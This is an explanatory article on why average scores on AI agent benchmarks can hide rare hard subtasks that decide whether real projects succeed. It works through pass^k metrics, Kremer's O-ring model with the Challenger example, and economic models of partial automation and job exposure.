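# Task-averaged benchmarks and the rare hard subtasks that decide real outcomes

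## What does an average benchmark score say about a job?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare their AI systems, and employers, governments and forecasters treat the results as evidence about the work those systems could take over. Most benchmarks report one number, the share of problems that a system solved. More and more of the systems tested are agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing a file or querying a database, over many steps until it finishes a piece of work. An agent that solves 95% of a benchmark may be nearly ready for the job the benchmark imitates, or it may fail at the one part of the job on which the rest depends, and the score alone can't distinguish the two cases.

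### Jobs, tasks and subtasks

Economists commonly treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, because a new technology rarely takes over a whole occupation at once and instead changes the cost or speed of particular activities within it. David Autor and co-authors popularized this approach in 2003 (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating time spent on work tasks*). The usual inventory of tasks for the United States is O\*NET, a Department of Labor database that lists 18,796 tasks for 1,016 occupations. In this sense, writing prose is a task, and writing the third chapter of a particular novel is an instance of that task. Benchmark problems are instances, although the AI literature calls them tasks.

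A subtask is a part of a job or project that a worker can do well or badly on its own. How finely to divide the work is partly a matter of choice. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), an index of how far AI reaches into occupations, instructs a language model to split each O\*NET task into two to five subtasks and then label the whole task by its "bottleneck", meaning the subtasks that take up most of the worker's time. In a stricter sense, a bottleneck is a subtask whose failure removes most or all of the value of the rest of the work, and it may take little time. For example, confirming the account number on a wire transfer takes a minute, but getting it wrong can cost the whole payment.

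### How benchmarks turn results into a score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. GSM8K, for instance, uses grade-school word problems, scored by exact match with the right answer, to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The problems in any benchmark are a sample from a much larger set its makers could have used.

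The task-averaged score is the mean success rate over that sample. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, averages the scores from repeated attempts at each task, then averages the results over the N tasks. Every task gets a weight of 1/N, whether it represents something a worker does hourly or once a year. *Work Agents*, a survey of 79 benchmarks by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), describes the share of successful tasks as the most common outcome score.

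Benchmarks differ in what they count as a success. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, a test built from legal, consulting and banking work, reports both a mean score, the average percentage of grading criteria an agent meets, and the percentage of tasks on which it meets all of them. A contract with nine clauses right and one wrong earns partial credit in the mean score but does not count as a completed task.

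Agents also get different results on different attempts at the same task, so testers use three figures. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the tasks. If every attempt is scored as either a pass or a fail, pass@1 is the task-averaged score. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k attempts. Pass^k, read "pass hat k", is the share that it solves in all k attempts.

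To estimate them, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate of pass^k for that task is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. This is the fraction of those choices that contain only successes. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts, then for k = 2 its estimated pass^k is 28/45, or 62%, and its estimated pass@k is 44/45, or 98%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that putting the observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a pass@k that is consistently too low.

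In *τ-bench*, a simulated customer-service desk, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. They argued that pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, suits programming when good automatic tests can pick out a version that works. But an airline that handles the same kind of request thousands of times needs the agent to get it right every time. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61% of the retail tasks in one attempt and about 25% in all eight attempts.

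Agents with the same average score can differ in how their successes are spread across tasks, and the gaps between pass@1, pass@5 and pass^5 also help show that spread. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times on each of 500 software problems. An agent using one open-weight model, DeepSWE-preview, had a pass@1 of 34.4%. If it had had the same 34.4% chance on every problem, its pass@5 (at least one success in five tries) would have been near 88% and its pass^5 (success in all five) near half a percent. The measured values were 52.9% and 15.5%. So the agent solved some problems reliably and typically could not solve nearly half of them in five tries, and the average described neither group. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule that when success rates vary across tasks, pass^k is at least as large as the average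 raised to the power k.

The ranking of agents can depend on the metric. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Mercor's revised test in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest pass@1, at 68.6%, while GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass^4, at 56.3%.

### Two agents with the same average

Suppose a job is 95% common subtasks and 5% hard ones. Agent A succeeds on 99% of the common subtasks and 20% of the hard ones. Agent B succeeds on 95.05% of each kind. A benchmark that samples subtasks in the same proportions as the job gives A a score of 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 20% = 95.05%, the same as B.

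Suppose each agent now has a project of 19 common subtasks and one hard one. All twenty must succeed, and failures are independent. A finishes with probability 0.99^19 × 0.20, about 16.5%. B finishes with probability 0.9505^20, about 36%.

| Agent | Common subtasks | Hard subtasks | Average score | Projects finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 20% | 95.05% | 16.5% |
| B | 95.05% | 95.05% | 95.05% | 36% |
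| A, perfect on common subtasks | 100% | 20% | 96% | 20% |
| A, better on hard subtasks | 99% | 90% | 98.55% | 74% |

The bottom rows compare two ways of improving A. Eliminating all errors on the common subtasks, which make up nearly all of the work, raises the project rate only to 20%. Raising the success rate on hard subtasks to 90% brings the project rate to about 74%, but it moves the average by only 3.5 points, which on a leaderboard would look like a small gain near the maximum score.

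A is the better agent if a person can identify the hard subtask beforehand and do it without error. A then completes all nineteen of the other subtasks 83% of the time, and B only 38%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that two agents can have the same accuracy even if one always fails on the same known tasks and the other fails unpredictably.

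### Wrong weights, wrong aggregation, missing subtasks

An average benchmark score can mislead about a job if it weights subtasks wrongly, adds up results that can't meaningfully be added, or comes from a sample that leaves out the hard subtasks. Each problem needs a different fix, and agents A and B can illustrate all three.

If failing one subtask doesn't affect the others, but the hard 5% carry half of the value, then A delivers 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 20%, or 59.5%, of the value, and B delivers 95.05%. Adding up the subtask scores is still right here, but the benchmark should have weighted them by value instead of frequency.

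Economists who estimate AI's reach into occupations also have to choose how to weight tasks, and the choice affects their results a good deal. One widely used scheme gives full weight to an occupation's core tasks and half weight to supplemental ones. By that count, language models could help substantially with 44% of a massage therapist's tasks, such as keeping treatment records. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that those tasks fill 16% of the therapist's working time. When they reweighted all occupations by time, 11 of the 25 at the top of the exposure list changed. Measured exposure fell for most occupations and rose for the most exposed. The time estimates rest partly on a language model's judgments about which of two tasks takes longer, though Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also collected data from workers in several occupations to check them. Time spent on a task also doesn't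 measure its value. Barbers rate both cutting hair and sterilizing their instruments as highly important, though they presumably spend far more of the day cutting.

Averaging subtask scores goes wrong when subtasks are complements, meaning that doing one better raises the value of doing the others well. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) gives the example of a smartphone, which requires many tasks: design, the chip, the battery, the screen, assembly, quality control, transport and retail. A company can do 95% of this well and still not have a usable phone if the battery doesn't work. Giving the battery a larger weight in the average doesn't fix the problem, because the loss from a bad battery depends on how good everything else is. The O-ring model formalizes this idea by making output depend on the qualities of all tasks multiplied together.

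The remaining fault is that a benchmark may leave out the hard subtasks altogether. A then scores 99% and B 95.05%, even though A finishes fewer than half as many projects as B. No scoring rule can correct this, because the benchmark never measured the hard subtasks. Bean and colleagues give an example. The AIME mathematics exam forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a model's score on them does not predict how it handles large numbers. They also reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from 2018 to 2024 and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some items, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their items exclusively from data sets that were readily available.

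### What agent benchmarks sample

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares agent benchmarks with the labor market more directly. It maps 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, onto O\*NET's occupations and work activities, using samples from the larger benchmarks. A language model read each task description and named the matching branches of the database. Human annotators checked some of the matches and agreed with about 90% of them.

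Computer and mathematical work, mostly programming, dominates the benchmarks but accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management makes up 1.4% of the benchmark examples, although Wang and colleagues classify 88% of management work as digital. Legal work (70% digital) makes up 0.3% of the examples, and architecture and engineering (71% digital) makes up 0.7%. A chart from the study, described in The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding while ignoring 92% of the US labor market*, shows 8,622 computer and mathematical examples. If that count is comparable with the total of 19,179 in the paper's text, the share is about 45%. More than half of the matches would then be in other fields, which is hard to tell from the headline, though one task can match several fields.

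Benchmark tasks are also clearly concentrated in a few activities. Most involve getting information or working with computers, two of the 41 activities in the scheme, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. According to The Decoder, 6,840 tasks involve working with computers, while none involve guiding and motivating subordinates or developing teams. A manager's job includes both, but an agent's average score over all 43 benchmarks would provide no direct evidence of how well it does either.

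Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to benchmark makers favoring fields where tasks are easy to state and results are easy to verify. They also grant that software can do work in many other fields, so progress in programming may spread. Their study compares occupations and activities with one another, so it doesn't show whether benchmarks skip the hard subtasks within a single occupation. Benchmark makers may skip them for the same reason, since a subtask with an ambiguous goal, or a result that takes months to judge, is hard to test in any occupation. Some of the study's other findings fit this guess. Many benchmark tasks are simplified versions of real work, and 27% require only one skill.

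### When the average is a sound guide

The average score is a good guide to performance on a job when the tasks don't depend on each other, the test sample matches the work, and failures are easy to notice and redo. For example, a firm might use an agent to sort receipts into expense categories. One misfiled receipt doesn't affect the next, the firm can draw its test cases at random from last year's receipts, and a clerk who spots an error can correct it in seconds. Over twenty receipts, A and B each get 19.01 right on average, so the firm has little reason to prefer either.

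Easy retries help even when every subtask must succeed. If an agent can repeat each failed subtask until it works, and somebody can tell at once that it failed, A needs about 24 attempts on average to finish the twenty-part project and B needs about 21. This assumes that A has a one-in-five chance on every attempt at a hard subtask. If A instead solves one hard subtask in five every time and never solves the others, retries don't help and at least four projects in five stay unfinished. A's average on hard subtasks is 20% in both cases, but its pass@5 would be 67% in the first case and 20% in the second.

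The effort needed to notice a failure and redo the work depends on the failure. Rabanser and colleagues observe that a mean success rate counts a formatting slip and a deleted file equally. Only the slip is easy to fix, and even harmless errors require someone to check the work. Xu and colleagues cite work on human oversight in which agents with comparable accuracy when working alone needed different amounts of human assessment to meet the same deployment requirement.

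## How does an O-ring model let one weak subtask decide the result?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on January 28, 1986, and all seven people aboard died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to one joint in the right booster rocket, where rubber seals called O-rings failed to hold back hot gas. The commission found that the main engines, fuel tank, orbiter and payload had not contributed.

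In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer named a model of production after O-ring seals. He wanted to explain why modest differences in skill between countries might go with enormous differences in income. In his model, making a product takes many tasks, and a mistake in any one of them can wipe out much of the product's value. Other economists, including Gans and Goldfarb, have since used the same idea to study automation.

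### The production function

Kremer considers a firm whose product takes n tasks, with one worker on each. Its expected output is

k^α × (q1 × q2 × ... × qn) × n × B

- q1 to qn are the qualities of the tasks. The quality of a task is the share of the product's maximum value that one can expect to remain after the worker has done it, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- k is the firm's capital, such as machines, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much capital matters. One percent more capital raises output by about α percent.
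- B is what each worker would produce, with one unit of capital, if everyone did every task perfectly. Multiplying by n turns this into output for the whole firm.

In an O-ring model of a project with fixed size and equipment, output varies only with the product of the task qualities. Agent A's 16.5% chance of finishing a twenty-part project is such a product, 0.99^19 × 0.20. Collins (2013) calculates in *Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development* that a firm with ten tasks, each done at 95% quality, produces about 60% of what a perfect workforce would. If nine workers are flawless and the tenth fails half the time, the firm's output is halved.

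In Kremer's model, a worker with a quality of 0.95 could be one who ruins the product 5% of the time and otherwise works perfectly, or one who always leaves the product with 95% of its value. Kremer can treat the two alike because the firms in the model care only about expected output, but a customer might also care how much the products vary. With twenty tasks at 0.95, expected output is 36% of the maximum in both cases. Workers of the first kind would make 64% of the products worthless, while workers of the second kind would make every product at 36% of its full value. Multiplying an agent's benchmark pass rates assumes that it either does a subtask perfectly or ruins the whole result.

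The number of tasks in a job depends partly on how the job is divided. In Kremer's example, a waiter's work can count as one task done at a quality of 0.97, or as three tasks (taking orders, serving and collecting payment) done at about 0.99 each. The result is the same, since 0.99^3 is about 0.97. Dividing a job more finely on paper doesn't make it riskier, but switching from building bicycles to building cars does, because more things can go wrong with a car.

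### The gain from improving one task

A small improvement in one task raises output by the improvement times the product of all the other tasks' qualities, times the constant k^α × n × B. For agent A, each percentage point on the hard subtask adds 0.99^19, or 0.83 points, to the share of projects finished. A point on one of the common subtasks adds 0.99^18 × 0.20, or 0.17 points, about a fifth as much.

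Raising any one task's quality by 1% raises output by 1%, but a weak subtask has much more room to improve. A quality of 0.20 can rise fivefold, while a quality of 0.99 can rise by only about 1%. Because no quality exceeds 1, the product can never exceed the lowest quality, so a subtask with a quality of 0.20 limits the whole project to at most 0.20.

A project can be just as likely to fail without any weak subtask, though. If each of twenty subtasks has a success rate of about 92.3%, those rates also multiply to a 20% chance that the project succeeds. An evaluator who knows only that an agent finishes few projects can't tell whether the cause is one hard subtask or small error rates on many.

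A weak task also reduces the gain from improving any other task. Kremer imagines an economy in which quality halves in two tasks, machine maintenance and accounting. Output falls by 75%, and so does the gain from doing any other task better, which gives workers in the other tasks less reason to train.

### Who works with whom, and for how much

Suppose a product takes two tasks, and the economy has two workers of quality qH and two of a lower quality qL. Pairing workers of equal quality gives a total output of qH² + qL², while pairing each high-quality worker with a low-quality one gives 2 × qH × qL. The difference is (qH − qL)², which is positive whenever the qualities differ. With qualities of 0.9 and 0.5, equal pairs produce 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06, and mixed pairs produce 0.90.

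In a competitive market, this sorting happens through bidding. A firm whose other workers are excellent gains the most from one more excellent worker, so it offers the highest wage. Kremer uses this to explain why secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks. By the same arithmetic, an agent that is weak at one subtask does the most damage in a process where everything else goes well.

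When everyone in a firm has the same quality q, the product of the qualities is q^n, and the wage is (1 − α) × q^n × B × k^α. Better workers also get more capital, because they waste less of the money spent on machines, and this makes wages proportional to q^(n/(1 − α)). If a product takes ten tasks and α is one third, the exponent is 15, and a worker with q = 0.99 earns 86% more than a worker with q = 0.95.

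Because of this steepness, an average can also understate progress. If an agent improves from 95% to 99% on each of twenty subtasks, its benchmark score rises by four points, but the share of projects it finishes rises from 36% to 82%.

### From substitutes to complements

How far strength in one task can make up for weakness in another varies from job to job. Economists express it as the elasticity of substitution, σ, and often work with a function that keeps σ constant, known as the CES function:

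Y = (a1 × x1^ρ + a2 × x2^ρ + ... + an × xn^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here x1 to xn are the amounts or qualities of the tasks, and the weights a1 to an add up to 1. As σ grows without limit, ρ approaches 1 and Y becomes a weighted average, like an ordinary benchmark score. As σ approaches 1, Y approaches a weighted product, x1^a1 × x2^a2 × ... × xn^an. As σ approaches 0, Y approaches the smallest x.

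Agents A and B have the same average, but their results diverge as σ falls. In the table, the common subtasks have a weight of 95% and the hard ones 5%.

| Elasticity | How the subtasks combine | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Weighted average | 95.05% | 95.05% |
| 1 | Weighted product | 91.4% | 95.05% |
| 0.5 | Between product and minimum | 82.7% | 95.05% |
| 0.3 | Between product and minimum | 61.5% | 95.05% |
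| 0.1 | Between product and minimum | 27.9% | 95.05% |
| Approaching 0 | Minimum | 20% | 95.05% |

When tasks are perfect substitutes, A's strength on common work fully offsets its weak spot. At an elasticity of 1, the weak spot lowers the result by a few points, and would lower it less if it had a smaller weight. Near 0, the weights stop mattering, and the hard subtask determines the result even if it is a tiny part of the work. Jones and Tonetti (2026), who use the function to simulate economic growth in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, point out that with any elasticity below 1, total output would stay finite even if output of every task but one were infinite.

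The O-ring model has an elasticity of 1, and A scores 91.4% in the row for that elasticity but finishes only 16.5% of its projects. The two figures differ because, in a project of twenty equally weighted subtasks, the weighted product raises each subtask's quality to the power of one twentieth, while the O-ring function uses an exponent of 1. Losses therefore compound across the subtasks, and the O-ring result is 91.4% to the twentieth power, or about 16.5%.

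Kremer also considers a version with exponents below 1/n. Good workers still gain most from good colleagues, but a given difference in quality produces a smaller difference in output. Kremer regards the choice between these versions as an empirical question whose answer presumably varies by industry.

### A weak subtask that seldom comes up

The examples so far assume that every project includes the weak subtask. If only 1 project in 50 needs it, even an agent that always fails at it loses at most 2% of its projects to that failure. If a share f of projects need the subtask, the agent's quality at it is q, and everything else goes right with probability R, the agent finishes R × (1 − f × (1 − q)) of its projects. If all of agent A's projects include the nineteen common subtasks but only 1 in 50 includes the hard one, it finishes 81% of them.

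A rare subtask can still decide the result if enough of the value depends on it. If the 1 project in 50 is worth fifty times as much as any other, it accounts for about half of the total value, and A's 80% failure rate on the hard subtask removes about 40% of what A would otherwise deliver. Harm from failures can also decide the result. If each failure does damage worth 100 ordinary projects, the expected damage is 0.02 × 0.80 × 100, or 1.6 projects' worth for every project attempted, and the firm would be better off without the agent. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, because damage to a single link can do so much harm.

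Every shuttle launch required the joints to seal, but the cold that made this subtask dangerous for Challenger was rare. The air temperature that morning was 36°F, 15 degrees below that of any earlier launch. The Presidential Commission found that a compressed O-ring is five times as responsive in returning to its shape at 75°F as at 30°F. Signs of heat damage or leakage at the O-rings had appeared after four of the 21 launches at 61°F or warmer, and after every colder launch. None of the 24 earlier launches had ended in disaster, a success rate of 100%, so only someone who sorted the damage by temperature could see the warning.

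### Inspection, rework and spares

Kremer's basic function doesn't include inspection, second attempts or spares. Adding them can greatly improve A's results. In the table below, the nineteen common subtasks stay at 99% with no checks, and only the way the hard subtask is handled changes. The table assumes that the skilled person succeeds 99% of the time and that the checks never reject good work.

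| Handling of the hard subtask | Its quality | Projects finished |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no check | 20% | 16.5% |
| A check catches 90% of failures, and the agent tries once more | 34.4% | 28.4% |
| A check catches 50% of failures, and a skilled person redoes the work | 59.6% | 49.2% |
| A check catches 90% of failures, and a skilled person redoes the work | 91.3% | 75.4% |
| Three independent attempts, and a reliable test picks one that works | 48.8% | 40.3% |
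| Ten independent attempts, and a reliable test picks one that works | 89.3% | 73.7% |
| Three independent attempts, and success requires at least two to be right | 10.4% | 8.6% |

With rework, the quality of the subtask rises from q to q + (1 − q) × d × h, where d is the share of failures the check catches and h is the chance that the second attempt succeeds. Failures that nobody notices don't get fixed, so if q is 20% and the check catches half of the failures, quality can reach at most 60%, even if every second attempt succeeds.

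Kremer assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. Extra attempts by a software agent can replace quality when a test can pick out the attempt that worked, which is the situation pass@k describes. Without such a test, extra attempts can make things worse. Agent A gets the hard subtask wrong four times in five, so a majority vote over its attempts will usually choose a wrong answer.

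The timing of a check matters too. In a sequential version of the model, Kremer lets workers discard a defective product before anyone does more work on it. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. A late mistake destroys more work than an early one, so the best workers belong at the end. The order of subtasks doesn't change the share of projects A finishes, which is 16.5%. But if A drops a project at the first failure, it attempts about 110 subtasks per finished project when the hard subtask comes last, and about 27 when it comes first.

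Checks take time, so a firm may prefer to check only some of the steps. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model this choice for work in which every step is necessary. Their example is a data scientist who defines a question, finds data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. An AI system might do the middle three steps, with the scientist checking only the report. In their model, checking the report takes the same effort however many steps came before it, but each added step lowers the chance that the report is right. If the system does each of three steps correctly 90% of the time, the report is right 73% of the time. The check gives the scientist a chance to catch errors before the presentation.

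Kremer's O-ring model favors matching workers of similar skill, but the result reverses when one worker can cover for another. If either of two pilots can land a plane, the flight fails only when both fail, which happens with probability (1 − q1) × (1 − q2), where q1 and q2 are the pilots' chances of success. If two pilots each succeed 90% of the time and two others 50% of the time, pairing equals gives crews that succeed 99% and 75% of the time, or 87% on average, while mixed crews succeed 95% of the time. A weak agent should therefore work with a strong partner when either can do the task.

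### When failures share a cause

A spare protects a project only to the extent that it fails for different reasons than the part it backs up. Suppose each of two seals fails once in 100 launches. If the failures are independent, both seals fail together once in 10,000 launches. If a tenth of each seal's failures come from a cause that disables both, they fail together about once in 900 launches.

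Each of Challenger's booster joints had a second O-ring in case the first failed, and in 1980 NASA rated the joint "1R", with the R standing for redundant. But according to the Presidential Commission, pressure inside the motor could bend the joint open and loosen the second ring. NASA acknowledged in the 1980 listing that nobody could verify the backup once pressure passed about 40% of its expected maximum. It removed the R in December 1982, but several managers still believed that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

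*SRM O-Ring Erosion/Potential Failure Criticality* (Boisjoly, July 1985) described a nozzle joint in which the first ring had never sealed and the second had eroded. Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster's manufacturer, warned that the same could happen in the joints between booster segments. On the morning of the launch, the cold slowed both rings, and ice may have hindered the second.

Shared causes of failure have the opposite effect when every subtask must succeed. An agent that succeeds at each of twenty subtasks 95% of the time will complete 36% of projects if its failures are independent, but 95% if they all fall in the same 5% of projects. Multiplying its success rates can therefore greatly underestimate how often it completes a project, and only measurements on whole projects can show by how much.

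Kremer's function requires losses to multiply, but a single flaw doesn't have to destroy all of a product's value. Garments with slight imperfections, for example, sell at half price. If failing the hard subtask halved a project's value, A's quality on that subtask would be 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.5, or 0.60. A would then deliver about 50% of the possible value, three times as much as if failure eliminated all of it.

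### Which work fits the model

The O-ring model fits work in which every part has to be right and mistakes are hard to catch or repair, such as a rocket launch or an irreversible wire transfer. Kremer also gives the example of companies that fail because of bad marketing despite excellent design, manufacturing and accounting.

Firms look for ways around a bottleneck. McDonald's in Russia couldn't buy beef of the quality it needed and had no permission to import it, so it arranged its own production. The drawback, Kremer notes, is that the firm then depends on a longer chain of tasks.

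The O-ring model fits poorly when only the best result counts. Collins argues that modern growth comes mainly from people having great ideas, and that less skilled people do not drag down such work in the way the model implies. An agent that proposes ten research ideas, each with a one-in-ten chance of being good, has a 65% chance of producing at least one good idea. The bad ideas do little harm if somebody can recognize the good one. Much other work falls between the O-ring case and the best-result case, with some tasks more sensitive to quality than others. In Kremer's example, an orchestra might depend more on its violinist than on its cellist.

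### Evidence that tasks are complements

Most of the evidence for the O-ring model comes from whole economies. Kremer cites large wage gaps between countries and the sorting of workers into firms by skill, but acknowledges that each pattern may have several causes.

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, partly based on research on how easily firms replace labor with capital. One review of that research found an average elasticity of 0.3, and other recent studies found values between 0.4 and 0.7. In Jones and Tonetti's model, these figures are upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because a firm can automate whole tasks when labor becomes expensive, which makes capital and labor look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

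A second argument is based on what computers earn. In the late 1990s the share of US private business income going to information technology rose from about 3.7% to 4.3%. It has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. One would expect this if the elasticity of substitution is below 1, because the price of an increasingly abundant input then falls faster than its use grows. Neither argument is based on direct measurements of subtasks within a project. A firm has years to reorganize around expensive labor, but an agent halfway through a project may have no substitute for the step it can't do. Inspection and rework, on the other hand, make a single weak step less decisive.

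Demirer and colleagues came closer to studying individual jobs by combining O\*NET tasks with data on how people use Anthropic's AI and the order in which workers perform the tasks. AI did consecutive tasks far more often than expected by chance, and it was more likely to do a given kind of task when it also did the neighboring ones. Among workflows with the same share of tasks suited to AI, people used AI for less of the work when those tasks were scattered. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so the researchers had a language model generate it, but they found the same clustering in business processes whose order practitioners had documented. These patterns suggest that the value of automating a task depends on the tasks around it, which a count of suitable tasks leaves out, but they don't show how much value a project loses when one task fails.

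## What happens when AI does everything except the hard subtasks?

A firm that knows which subtask an agent fails can give that subtask to a person and leave the rest to machines. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models this division of labor. It keeps Kremer's assumption that task qualities multiply, and adds a worker with a fixed number of hours. When machines take over some tasks, the worker has more time for the others and does them better, which also raises the value of the machines' work. In this model, labor income can rise even as machines take over part of the job.

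### The focus effect

In the model, a worker has h hours for a job with n tasks, and each hour spent on a task adds a to its quality. The best plan is to spend h/n hours on each task, which gives an output of

(ah/n)^n

The firm can also rent machines that do k of the tasks at a fixed quality θ. The worker then divides the same hours among the remaining n − k tasks, and output becomes

θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k)

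The improvement in the worker's remaining tasks is the "focus effect", as Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, calls it.

Suppose a job has ten tasks and ah equals 8. Without machines, the worker does each task at a quality of 0.8, and output is 0.8^10, or about 0.107. If machines do five of the tasks at quality θ, the worker can spend twice as long on each of the other five and do them at a quality of 1.6. Output is then θ^5 × 1.6^5, which exceeds 0.107 if θ is above 0.40. The firm therefore gains even if the machines do their tasks only slightly more than half as well as the worker did.

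The threshold depends on how many tasks the machines take. If they take k of n tasks, it is the worker's original quality times ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k). In this example, the threshold is 0.31 when machines take one task and 0.62 when they take nine. It is 0.80 when they take all ten, because no worker is left to use the freed time.

A quality of 1.6 makes sense if quality means something like the value of a lawyer's strategy, which more thought might keep improving, but not if it means the chance of getting a task right. A probability can't exceed 1, so doubling the time spent on the remaining tasks raises their quality from 0.8 to 1 at most. Output is then at most θ^5, and automation raises it only if θ exceeds 0.64.

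Even that may be too generous, since the last errors often take the longest to remove. In the third row of the table below, doubling the time removes four fifths of the worker's remaining failures.

| Effect of doubling the time per task | Quality of the worker's five tasks | Machine quality needed to raise output |
|---|---|---|
| Quality doubles, with no upper limit | 1.6 | 0.40 |
| Quality rises to a limit of 1 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
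| Diminishing returns | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| No effect | 0.8 | 0.80 |

Machines with a quality of 0.5 would triple output in the first row and cut it by 71% in the second, so the claim that mediocre automation helps depends heavily on the assumption that quality is unbounded. The limit on quality also ends the focus effect early. With ah equal to 8, the worker can do eight tasks perfectly once machines do two. Automating a third task frees time that can't improve the product. The firm can either use that time to make more of the product or employ fewer people.

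The worker also has to be able to use the freed time. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) observes that most models of this kind, including Gans and Goldfarb's, let workers shift effort freely between tasks. That is plausible for a lawyer who shifts time from reading documents to strategy, but less so when the remaining task is hard because the worker lacks a skill. In the model, the machines also need no supervision. If checking their work took a fifth of the worker's hours, the threshold in the first row would rise from 0.40 to 0.50.

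### Why firms may automate several tasks at once

Automating one task changes the gain from automating the next. Suppose quality has no upper limit and machines have a quality of 0.8. The first machine adds 0.17 to output, while the fifth adds 1.13, because by then the worker does the remaining tasks much better.

This can make adoption sudden even when the technology improves smoothly. Suppose each machine costs the firm 0.4 units of output. At a machine quality of 0.72, the firm does best with no machines. At 0.73, it does best with five, which automate half of the job. One machine would still cost more than it adds, but five bring output to 2.17 at a cost of 2.0, leaving the firm with 0.17 instead of the original 0.107.

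If quality can't exceed 1 and freed time has no other use, the same firm waits longer, until machine quality reaches about 0.95, and then automates a smaller bundle of two tasks. In either case, a firm that tries one tool on one task may be right that it's unprofitable but wrong to conclude that a package of tools would be too.

### Where the hard steps fall in a workflow

The model by Demirer and colleagues connects tasks differently, through a shared check. When a worker uses AI for a single step, they prompt the system and check its output until an attempt succeeds. If each attempt takes t hours of the worker's time and succeeds with probability q, the expected time is t/q. For a chain of AI steps, the expected time is the time needed to check the last step once, divided by the product of all the steps' success rates.

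Their worked example has three steps in a fixed order. The last column, t/q, gives the expected time if the AI system does that step alone.

| Step | Time by hand | Time per AI attempt | AI success rate | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive, but reliable for AI | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Hard for AI | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Easy for AI | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm decides step by step, the worker does the first two steps by hand and uses AI for the third, for a total of 35.4. Having AI do all three in a chain lowers the total to 4/(0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90), or 15.6. The plan with the lowest total gives AI the hard step, even though the worker does that step faster alone. Giving it to the worker would break the chain, and the worker would then have to check the time-consuming first step separately or do it by hand.

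The chain succeeds only 26% of the time, so the worker needs about four attempts on average. The saving depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that each attempt has an independent chance of success, which rules out an agent that always fails on the same cases. The second is that the check at the end reveals a mistake made two steps earlier.

The order of the steps matters even when their difficulty stays the same. Demirer and colleagues' second example has two hard steps, with the same figures as before, and two easier ones that take 8 by hand, 6 per AI attempt, and succeed 70% of the time. When easy and hard steps alternate, the firm does everything by hand, for a total of 28. When the two easy steps are adjacent, they can share a check, and the total falls to 24.2. AI becomes worth using when its success rate on the easy steps passes 61% if those steps are adjacent, but 75% if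 they alternate with hard ones. A benchmark that tests each step separately would give the two workflows the same average score.

### What exposure indices leave out

An exposure index estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, usually by adding up judgments about its tasks. In the best-known study, from 2023, Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock counted an activity as directly exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes. According to Imas, they found that about 80% of US workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected, and about 19% could have at least half affected. They measured where AI could be useful, but readers often take the figures as forecasts of lost jobs.

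Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such indices will overstate displacement when tasks are complements. If machines do five of ten tasks, an index might rate the job 50% exposed, but the firm still needs someone for the other five and may gain more from each hour of that person's work. The remaining tasks can also take more work than their number suggests. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a study of automated reviews, notes that success on routine cases doesn't reveal whether the remaining cases cost more than average. If AI handles 90% of cases but the other 10% take half of the working hours, it saves at most half of the labor.

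An exposure index can also understate the risk to a job. Imas compares a management consultant with a long-haul truck driver. Much of the consultant's research, data analysis, presentations and client meetings is exposed to AI, but a client still needs someone to bring the parts together. The driver's job scores lower on exposure, but it consists mostly of driving, so if a machine can drive the route, little work is left for the driver.

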